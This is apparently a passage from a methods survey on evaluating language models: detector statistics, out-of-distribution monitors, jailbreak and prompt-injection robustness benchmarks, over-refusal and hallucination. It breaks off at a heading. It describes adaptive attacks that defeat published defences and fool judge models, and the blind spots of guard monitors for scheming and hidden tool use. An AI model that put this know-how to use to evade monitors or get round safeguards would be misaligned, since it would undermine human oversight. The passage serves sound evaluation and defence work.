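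Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, used real data to measure how much reporting only the best of many classifiers understates the error rate. They shuffled the diagnoses in two sets of gene measurements, which removed any real link between genes and disease, and ran 124 variants of standard classifiers. The median error of the best variant was 41% on the prostate cancer data and 31% on the colon cancer data. The colon figure exaggerates the effect because one class is larger, so always guessing that class would give an error below 50%. A researcher can check a detector the same way, by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search to see what best score arises by chance.

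Even a random seed can be a choice of this kind. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds on each of four chat models. The seed in the released software ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. They do not infer how the developers chose that seed, but a single run with it makes MTK look better than most other seeds would.

Choosing a threshold requires the same care, as does deciding whether high scores mean normal or abnormal. The remedy is to make every choice on separate validation data and use the test data once. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) describes nested cross-validation, which can be used when there are too few cases for a separate validation set. An inner loop tunes the detector on part of the data, and an outer loop tests it on cases that were not used for tuning. The process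 repeats with different parts held out.

### Small samples, missing baselines and p-values

A score from a few abnormal cases needs a confidence interval, and the textbook formula often gives one that is too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small benchmarks and found that, with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test cases, also did poorly on small samples. If a detector catches all 20 of 20 abnormal cases, the textbook interval has zero width, as if 100% detection were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the methods the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100%.

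This problem is often overlooked in small subgroups. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.865 ± 0.080 on the longest outputs and another had 0.803 ± 0.106. The paper calls this difference unresolvable with only 31 cases. When two models are tested on the same cases, as a teacher and its student usually are, a paired comparison of their results on each case can detect smaller differences.

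A high score also means little until it is compared with a simple method's score on the same test. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors, many of which use a model's hidden states. On HaluEval, where their prompts contained both a correct and a false answer, a simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 with no access to the model. Their own detector scored 0.96 there but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely, which means that much of the higher score came from how the test was built.

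Answer length is another useful baseline. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the average length of several sampled answers detected false answers from a Llama model with an AUROC of 0.72. Semantic entropy, a well-known method that measures how much the meaning varies between samples, reached 0.77. That is 0.27 above chance (0.5) but only 0.05 above answer length. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline based only on the number of steps taken so far.

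A detector can have a small p-value even when its AUROC is too low to be useful. The usual test is the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is a rescaled AUROC (*Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, 2017). With enough data, this test detects any departure from an AUROC of 0.5, however small (*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, 2025). With 5,000 normal and 5,000 abnormal cases, an AUROC of 0.52 gives a p-value of about 0.0005, although the detector is barely better than chance. With 20 of each, a much better AUROC of 0.65 gives a p-value of about 0.10.

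## Measuring out-of-distribution detection and robustness

Testing a model on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires a definition of OOD. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input x as OOD if p(x) < ε, where p is the training distribution and ε is a small threshold. The paper notes that this definition is hard to apply to large language models because their training data are often secret and very broad. Training also has several phases, and it is unclear which of them p should describe. For example, Swahili may be common in a model's pretraining text but absent from the examples later used to train it to refuse harmful requests.

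### Choosing a reference distribution

One solution is to train a model from scratch on known text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Adding one typo each to a chosen share of the words therefore produces an input that is certainly unfamiliar, and a larger share produces a larger shift. On a larger scale, Lu and Liu's *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained models of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It used a held-out part of FineWeb-Edu as familiar text and 11 other collections as unfamiliar text. The largest model, after the longest training, had a perplexity of 6.8 on the familiar text and an average of 10.1 on the unfamiliar text.

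Another solution is to restrict the monitor's training data and leave the language model unchanged. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build the MOOD benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on 85,164 labelled conversations that exclude seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls. Those seven kinds form the OOD test sets. The guard models started from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, whose original training text may well have included such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn what is harmful mainly in later training.

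A company that monitors a deployed model can use its normal traffic as the reference distribution. An input is then "OOD" if it differs from that traffic, but the model may handle many such inputs well.

### Kinds of shift

A classification task has a joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x), and either factor can change. If only p(x) changes, the inputs are different but the correct label for any given input stays the same. A change in p(y | x) means that the same input has a new correct label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A detector that uses only inputs cannot catch this change, because a review with the new slang may be identical to an old one, so catching it requires recent examples with fresh labels.

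A language model has no single task, so a distribution shift can involve more than inputs and labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes changes in the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule. A model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training text, but fail when the same questions come up during a long task with software tools.

Shifts also differ in size. Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on a version of the PEGASUS summarisation model trained on BBC articles. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, explained below, had an AUROC of 0.69 on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, a near shift, and 0.998 on summaries of casual chats, a far one. An average over several test sets therefore depends heavily on how many of them are near shifts.

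### Detection scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely class:

max pᵢ(x), over all classes i

A low score suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Computing the score requires only the class probabilities, but it fails when a network is confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

The energy score uses the raw class scores fᵢ(x), called logits, before the network turns them into probabilities:

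E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

T is a temperature, usually 1, and high energy suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives one review logits of 5 and 1, and another review logits of 2 and −2. Both reviews have a maximum probability of 0.98, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Their energies are −5.0 and −2.0, so only the energy score separates them. Some papers, including *MM++* (2026), drop the minus sign, so that high values suggest an in-distribution input.

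Both scores require a fixed set of classes, so Hofmann and colleagues could use them on a classifier of machine sounds but not on summarisation or translation. An evaluator can still apply them to a language model by restricting it to a few permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and comparing their probabilities.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state lies from the hidden states of reference data. The evaluator runs the reference texts through the model, averages the hidden states of each text into one vector z, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix C of these vectors. The squared distance of a new text is

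d² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference data vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a text 3 units from the mean on only the first feature has d² = 9, while a text 10 units from the mean on only the second has d² = 1.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes the usual method for reference data with classes, which computes a mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest mean. The relative Mahalanobis distance also subtracts the distance to a general background distribution. According to *MahaVar* (2026), researchers introduced it to improve the detection of near shifts.

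Mahalanobis distance requires access to hidden states, which most commercial models do not provide. It also treats the reference data as a single cluster, or one cluster per class. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) instead measures the distance to the nearest training examples, because code from different projects forms many separate clusters. Averaging over tokens can also hide an anomaly. In a toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate them.

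Other detectors score the path through the hidden states, for example by the transition probabilities that Song and colleagues take from an abstract model.

Perplexity requires only token probabilities. For a text of L tokens, its logarithm is

−(1/L) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

High perplexity suggests that a text is abnormal, but perplexity depends on wording as much as on content. A plain opinion in Shakespearean English may score as more abnormal than a strange request in ordinary English. Without the division by L, every added token would make a text look more abnormal, but the division also means that a few odd tokens have little effect on a long text. For example, if normal tokens have an average surprise (−log p) of 2 and ten odd tokens have 8, the odd tokens raise the average of a 50-token text from 2 to 3.2, but that of a 500-token text only to 2.12. Feng and colleagues found this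 dilution in conversations where an assistant lies about a software call, since only a small part of such a conversation is unusual.

### Shifted test sets

The best-known restyled test set comes from DecodingTrust. Wang and colleagues took 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard set of film review excerpts with sentiment labels, and made ten new versions of each. Two versions change individual words: one adds typos and extra spaces, and the other swaps in Shakespearean forms such as "doth". The other eight rewrite the whole sentence in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, with a close and a freer version for each style. Including the originals, this makes 9,592 sentences, which matches the count given by Deniz and colleagues. Song and colleagues count 873 originals and 8,730 restyled sentences.

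The table combines Wang and colleagues' results for the 2023 models with newer results from Deniz and colleagues, who do not report accuracy on the original sentences.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 88.7 | 94.4 | – | – |
| Typos and extra spaces | 87.4 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Bible, close | 71.0 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
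| Bible, freer | 63.1 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 86.6 |
| Mean of all ten versions | 75.0 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 91.6 |

GPT-5 is barely better than the GPT-4 of 2023, and no better on the freer biblical version. Faulty labels are a likely reason. Each restyled sentence keeps the label of its original, but a free rewrite can change the sentiment, as in Song and colleagues' example of a Shakespearean rewrite. A model that classifies the new sentence correctly then counts as wrong. People would have to relabel the restyled sentences to find out how many of the remaining errors are real.

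The set has other problems as a test of detection. OOD sentences make up 91% of it, so a detector that flags everything has a precision of 91%. Software generated all of the OOD sentences, so a detector may respond to traces of that software instead of an unfamiliar style. The 11 versions of a sentence are not independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. The set has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it.

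Texts written after a model's training data ends are more clearly new to it. Wang and colleagues used 855 multiple-choice news questions from 2020 as familiar data and 263 from January to March 2023 as OOD data. But some recent questions are easy to guess, so a correct answer does not prove that the model knew it. Such sets also go out of date as new models are trained on more recent text. The date of an event matters much less for a model that can search the web.

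New domains, such as the code, legal and medical texts in Lu and Liu's 11 collections, represent the shifts that a deployed model is likely to encounter. But domains also differ in how predictable their text is, so a higher perplexity on legal judgments may mean either that they differ from the model's training data or that they are hard for any model to predict. Lu and Liu avoid this problem by comparing models on the same collections and reporting the percentage change on each. If a model was trained on most of the public web, evaluators cannot assume that any of the 11 collections is new to it.

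### Accuracy and drop

Evaluators measure OOD robustness either as accuracy on the shifted data or as the drop from accuracy on the reference data:

drop = accuracy on reference data − accuracy on shifted data

OOD accuracy and the drop in accuracy can rank models differently. In *MMDT* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, GPT-4o had an OOD accuracy of 51.68% after a drop of 16%, while CogVLM, an open model, had 51.26% after a drop of only 7.5%. GPT-4o is slightly more robust by accuracy, but CogVLM is much more robust by drop because it started lower. Accuracy matters more when choosing a model to use on the shifted data. The drop better measures how sensitive a model is to the shift, but it should never be reported alone, since a model that guesses at random on both sets has a drop of zero.

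Refusals complicate both measures. On the news questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 77.4% for 2020 to 20.2% for 2023, while GPT-3.5's fell from 73.5% to 44.5%. But GPT-4 declined to answer 72.6% of the 2023 questions, compared with 35.7% for GPT-3.5. When it answered, it was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-3.5. Counting refusals as errors therefore makes GPT-4 look far less robust, even though refusing most of these questions is the better behaviour. If only answers are counted, GPT-4 looks slightly more robust than GPT-3.5.

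Accuracy also depends on the examples in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified 64.6% of the freer Shakespearean sentences correctly. Eight ordinary examples raised this to 67.7%, and eight Shakespearean ones raised it to 74.2%. A comparison of models should therefore use the same examples for every model and report their style.

A derived model can do well on its target task and still get much worse at others. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found that student models with similar accuracy on their target tasks lost either almost nothing or more than 11 points on seven other benchmarks, depending on the learning rate.

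*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries* also measures detection and robustness together. It sorts test cases by their distance from the training data, divides them into ten equal groups and computes each group's error rate. Distance is a useful warning of failure if the error rate rises steadily with it. If the error rate is flat, the detector is finding unfamiliar inputs that the model handles as well as any others.

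### Comparisons of detectors

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an early study by Liu and colleagues found that Llama models detected OOD inputs well without fine-tuning and better after fine-tuning on the reference data. Newer comparisons that use near shifts and strict limits on false alarms are less favourable to large language models.

Hofmann and colleagues compared detectors on the BBC summarisation model. Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average over tokens with several learned weighted averages, so that a few unusual tokens can dominate the score. Deep SVDD, an older method, trains a small network to map normal inputs close to one point and measures the distance from it. The table gives the AUROC of each detector. Perplexity is calculated on the summary the model writes, while the other scores use hidden states from the input article.

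| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit posts | Casual chats | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Almost all the difference between the methods based on hidden states comes from the two news collections. Perplexity is worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the model tends to be more confident in its summaries of these than in its summaries of BBC articles. This may be partly due to a known failure of such models, which sometimes summarize a CNN article with only "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that a model can produce with high confidence.

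The ranking changes on translation from English to French, where perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.72, about the same as Mahalanobis distance. According to Hofmann and colleagues, uncertainty about the wording is a better sign of an unfamiliar input in translation because a sentence has few correct translations, whereas a news article has many equally good summaries. Even AP-OOD reached only 0.77 on translation, and it accepted 70% of OOD inputs at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones. Most of these tests used older models that encode the whole input before writing the output. The only model the team tested of the kind now used for chat was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards.

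Feng and colleagues tested detectors as an addition to a guard model. They combined the two scores as

S = S_guard + λ × S_OOD

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar kinds of harm. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations caused a false alarm. The results below are for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows five of the seven OOD sets, and the mean covers all seven plus a set of familiar harmful conversations. The last column is the false alarm rate on harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

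| Share flagged (%) | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Extreme flattery | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Mean of eight sets (seven OOD, one familiar) | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 46.3 | 37.1 | 49.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 61.1 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 44.8 | 98.4 |
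| With both | 70.0 | 51.4 | 59.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 97.8 |

The mean rises by up to 7 points overall and by up to 8 (from 31.3% to 39.2%) on the seven OOD sets alone. This gain is worth the overhead. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with the best OOD detector did at least as well as a guard model 20 times larger without a detector. An ensemble of five guard models did not help, because their outputs were nearly the same.

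However, the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation and almost no insecure code. An unfamiliar language evidently changes the hidden states much more than an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. When Feng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a Qwen2.5 guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Conversations containing flattery lay along the same line, so the distance added little for detecting it. They suggest that training erases distinctions that do not matter for the training data. If so, no detector that relies on hidden states, including an abstract model, could recover those distinctions.

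Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data cut the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average detection stayed at 44.8%. Developers can therefore remove a known source of false alarms with only a few examples, but this doesn't help with harmless inputs that nobody has thought to collect. The 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations is thus weak evidence of the rate after deployment.

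## Measuring adversarial robustness

Users can send out-of-distribution inputs by accident, but an adversarial input comes from someone trying to cause a failure. A robustness score therefore means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know, how much effort they may use, and what counts as a failure.

### The parts of a threat model

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, limits the attacker's changes with a perturbation budget ε. The attacker may replace a text x with any text x′ for which

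d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is a measure of distance between texts. Hamming distance counts substituted tokens in texts of equal length. Levenshtein distance also counts insertions and deletions. Semantic distance compares numerical representations of the two texts, which a separate model computes.

None of these distances measures differences in meaning exactly. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning at a Levenshtein distance of 1, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Semantic distance handles paraphrases better, but its value depends on the model that computes the representations. Studies that compare language models should therefore all use the same model to compute them.

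In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and hidden states. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and receives either output probabilities or just the finished text. Deniz and colleagues assume a black-box attacker and leave the providers' content filters on, because ordinary users encounter the models that way. Their scores for commercial models therefore measure the model and its filters together. For a model with public weights, a black-box score may understate the risk, since a real attacker could study the weights.

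An attacker's effort matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computation on a cluster can break it.

### Wrong answers and forbidden content

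Research on adversarial robustness covers two different failures. In the first, an attacker alters an ordinary input, such as a film review, so that the model gives it the wrong label. The alteration must preserve the meaning, or the original label no longer applies. In the second, an attacker tries to make the model produce content or take actions that it should refuse. The attacker may be a user who tries to get around the developer's rules with a jailbreak, or a third party who uses prompt injection, placing instructions in material the model processes for someone else. These attacks need not stay close to any original text.

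A model's resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of its resistance to altered classification inputs, and vice versa. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.5 for jailbreak robustness but only 61.6 on altered inputs, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 for jailbreak robustness and 77.2 on altered inputs.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all items that a model answers correctly under attack. The attack success rate, as Wang, Xu and colleagues define it in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), counts only the items that the model answered correctly before the attack, and gives the share of these that it then gets wrong. If the attack never corrects a wrong answer,

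robust accuracy = accuracy before attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The two measures can rank models differently, as can OOD accuracy and the drop in accuracy. The table shows two models tested on 1,000 items each.

| | Right before attack | Right under attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Errors under attack, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 630 | 63% | 30% | 37% |
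| Model B | 700 | 560 | 56% | 20% | 44% |

Model A gives more correct answers under attack, while model B loses a smaller share of what it could do.

Some papers use the last column as the attack success rate. In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues define robust accuracy as 1 minus the attack success rate, so every error under attack counts as a successful attack. By that definition, model A is better on both measures. A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which items it counts.

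Averaging over attack methods also makes a model look safer than it is. If three methods each succeed on a different 10% of items, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%.

### AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++

*Adversarial GLUE* introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Some methods change words, others change whole sentences, and people wrote some of the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues aimed the automatic attacks at BERT and RoBERTa, leading language classifiers of the time. ELECTRA, a similar model, averaged 93.2 on GLUE but 41.7 on AdvGLUE. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 78% on AdvGLUE.

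For AdvGLUE++, Wang and colleagues used five word-level methods to attack three open chat models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. They then gave the altered texts to GPT-4, whose accuracy was between 56% and 63%, depending on which open model the attack had targeted. An attack built against one model can therefore work on another. In LUNA, Song and colleagues later used 11,484 of these texts to test how well an abstract model detects such attacks. The texts covered all five methods and three tasks: judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

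An altered text may no longer fit its original label, as with the restyled film reviews. Changing "funny" to "laughable" in a review can turn praise into an insult, even though a thesaurus may list the words as synonyms.

To remove such cases from AdvGLUE, Wang, Xu and colleagues had five people label each automatically generated text. They kept a text only if at least four people agreed and the majority label matched the original. About 90% of the generated texts failed this check or an earlier automatic one. That figure overstates how often the meaning changed, because the automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts for failing to fool other models or for changing too many words. Human review then ruled out more than half of the remaining texts, because annotators disagreed too much on 30–40% and gave another 20–30% a new label.

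Wang and colleagues don't mention a comparable human check when they describe how they built AdvGLUE++. Recent results from Deniz and colleagues suggest that AdvGLUE++ needed one. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy on AdvGLUE and then on AdvGLUE++.

| Accuracy (%) | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Entailment (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 / 86.2 | 83.3 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 52.8 |
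| Gemma4-31B | 79.1 / 82.7 | 84.6 / 61.2 | 87.7 / 57.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3 / 82.1 | 79.5 / 55.3 | 90.1 / 52.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.6 / 73.8 | 68.0 / 48.4 | 88.9 / 45.7 |

The last two tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. These models do little better than that on AdvGLUE++ entailment, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 also scored close to chance, at 45% to 52%. Wrong labels are a likelier explanation than successful attacks, because the attacks change only a few words and were aimed at much weaker models, yet nearly every strong model does poorly on entailment while sentiment scores barely change. Only new human labelling could confirm this. Until then, a low AdvGLUE++ score is weak evidence that a model lacks robustness.

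### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built *HarmBench* (2024) as a common standard for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. It lists 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to exhibit, in seven areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 include an image. 100 of the text behaviours come with background material, so that a helpful answer would give the user more than a web search could. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that realistic context of this kind makes jailbreaks succeed substantially more often.

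For N attack prompts x₁ … x_N that aim at a behaviour y, the attack success rate is

(1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's output and the classifier c returns 1 if the output exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Unlike AdvGLUE's measure, this one includes requests that the model would have granted without any attack. If a model complies with 20% of plain requests and 30% of attacked ones, the attack has added only 10 points. Evaluators should therefore report both figures. Paramkusham's unaltered HarmBench requests, for example, measure ordinary refusal and not resistance to attack.

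HarmBench also standardises details that earlier papers had left open. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum output length could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the maximum at 512 tokens. They reserved 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing. In their comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, no attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were not more robust.

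### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testing with a fixed set of attack prompts tends to overstate robustness. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, fixed prompts do not adjust to the defence, whereas an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can learn where the defence is weak. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

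*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each prompt injection defence it tested. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate over all defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, so the average gap for the two models was 15.8 points. Against some defences, fixed attacks had low success rates but adaptive attacks reached 50%.

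Adaptive attacks take a lot of computation, so the study ran them on only 40 cases per model. With so few cases, a rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%. The study also chose cases where the model was vulnerable, so the rates do not measure how often an attack would succeed in general.

Testing with fixed attacks can make the weaker defence look stronger. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, ACT and BCT. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, BCT did better against fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker on each defended model, the attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

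A new version of a model also needs to be tested with new attacks. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks designed for the new version succeeded far more often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for the next minor release. If robustness can change that much between neighbouring versions, evaluators cannot assume that a fine-tuned or distilled model is as robust as its source.

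Adaptive testing can prove that a weakness exists but cannot rule one out, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. Fixed test sets remain useful for repeatable comparisons and for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

### Judge error

An evaluator cannot read thousands of outputs by hand, so a classifier or judge model usually decides whether an attack succeeded. As with any detector, its false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If r is the true success rate, and the judge has a detection rate t and a false positive rate f, then

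measured success rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

With r = 2%, t = 90% and f = 3%, the measured rate is 4.7%, and more than 60% of the apparent successes are mistakes. For a model that resists most attacks, a difference of one or two points in the measured rate may come entirely from the judge's errors.

Mazeika and colleagues tested classifiers on three simple kinds of output: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many classifiers from earlier papers handled these poorly. The researchers also recommend scoring an attack with a different classifier from the one used to develop it, because optimising against the scoring classifier can produce attacks that fool it without eliciting the harmful behaviour.

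Deniz and colleagues graded their whole suite with two judge models, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. The choice between those two judges therefore hardly matters, but both could make the same mistakes. Judges can also be attacked. Maloyan's attacks on Gemma-3-4B as a judge succeeded up to 73.8% of the time, and a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring.

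### Over-refusal

Because a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more, evaluators need to pair that rate with over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Suppose one model engages with 20% of attack prompts and gives harmful output on 2% of all attack prompts, while another engages with 80% and gives harmful output on 8%. The first looks four times safer, but both give harmful output in 10% of the cases where they engage. The red-team study of Fable 5 similarly found that much of the model's apparent advantage under adaptive attack came from declining to engage. Those refusals prevent harm, but they don't make the model less likely to give harmful output once it engages.

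The result also depends heavily on which harmless requests the test contains. Deniz and colleagues use four tests of over-refusal. GPT-OSS-120B answered 92% of the requests in XSTest, which contains safe questions with alarming wording, but only 15% of those in OR-Bench, which contains requests close to the border of what is safe. GPT-4o answered 90% of the XSTest requests and 93% of the OR-Bench requests. Developers may reasonably disagree about borderline requests, so a low OR-Bench score can reflect a stricter policy, mistakes, or both. A test with clearly harmless requests gives less ambiguous evidence, and a sample of a product's real traffic best shows how over-refusal would affect its users.

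### Rewording and reordering without an attacker

Ordinary users also vary their inputs by making typos, rewording or reordering information. The average effect of these variations matters more than the worst case, because these users are not looking for the worst variation.

Ordinary rewording of the instructions can reduce a model's accuracy more than adversarial text does. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on unaltered pairs of questions with three versions of the instructions. It identified duplicates with 85.4% accuracy under short instructions, 61.1% under more explicit ones, and 79.6% under a version that also warned of altered inputs. With the short instructions, the adversarial texts in AdvGLUE reduced accuracy only to 82.0%. Averaged over all the tasks, the choice of instructions made a difference of just 5 points, so the average hides the much larger effect on this task.

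Swapping two paragraphs may leave the meaning intact but produce a large Levenshtein distance, so a small edit budget would exclude the swap. An evaluator can instead present the same answer options or documents in several orders, and report both the average accuracy and the share of items on which the answer stays the same. Accuracy alone may not reveal sensitivity to order, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain as many others.

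Maloyan's thesis studies robustness to "input sequence variations", where the variations are attacks, including prompt injections and hidden triggers planted during training. It therefore provides no direct evidence about harmless rewording, but its stability measure, R_stab, also suits harmless changes. R_stab compares the model's output probabilities at each output step before and after a small change to the input. If a classifier's confidence in "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, R_stab reflects the shift, while accuracy stays the same because the label has not changed.

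Maloyan subtracts the original model's R_stab from the fine-tuned model's, so a negative result means that fine-tuning has reduced robustness. A fair comparison requires the same input changes and instructions for both models. Otherwise a difference in instructions, which lowered GPT-3.5's score by up to 24 points, could be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

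## Measuring hallucination

A test for hallucination needs a standard of truth, such as a document, a reference answer or evidence from the web. That standard determines which kinds of hallucination the test can find. The test does not need unfamiliar or hostile inputs, because a model can hallucinate on an ordinary question from an honest user.

### Sources and facts

Suppose an article says that a factory in Lille employs 400 people, but the true number is 450. A model's summary of the article might contain any of these claims:

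| Claim in the summary | Compared with the article | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| The factory employs 600 people | Contradicted | False |
| The factory opened in 1998 | Neither confirmed nor refuted | True or false |
| The factory employs 400 people | Supported | False |

An evaluator needs only one passage of the article to find the error in the first claim. For the second, a person or judge model has to check the whole article, because support could appear anywhere in it. The third claim agrees with the article, so finding its error requires independent evidence. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, an evaluator can test only whether the answer is true.

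Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Under the usual definition, an extrinsic claim may well be true. Kalai and colleagues illustrate intrinsic hallucination by asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3.

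Medical researchers often count several kinds of error as hallucination. According to *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of medical summarisation, the "hallucination" criterion in scoring guides covers unsupported claims, nonsense and contradictions. A hospital cannot tell from such a score whether a model alters the facts in a patient's record or adds facts from elsewhere.

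### How often a model answers falsely

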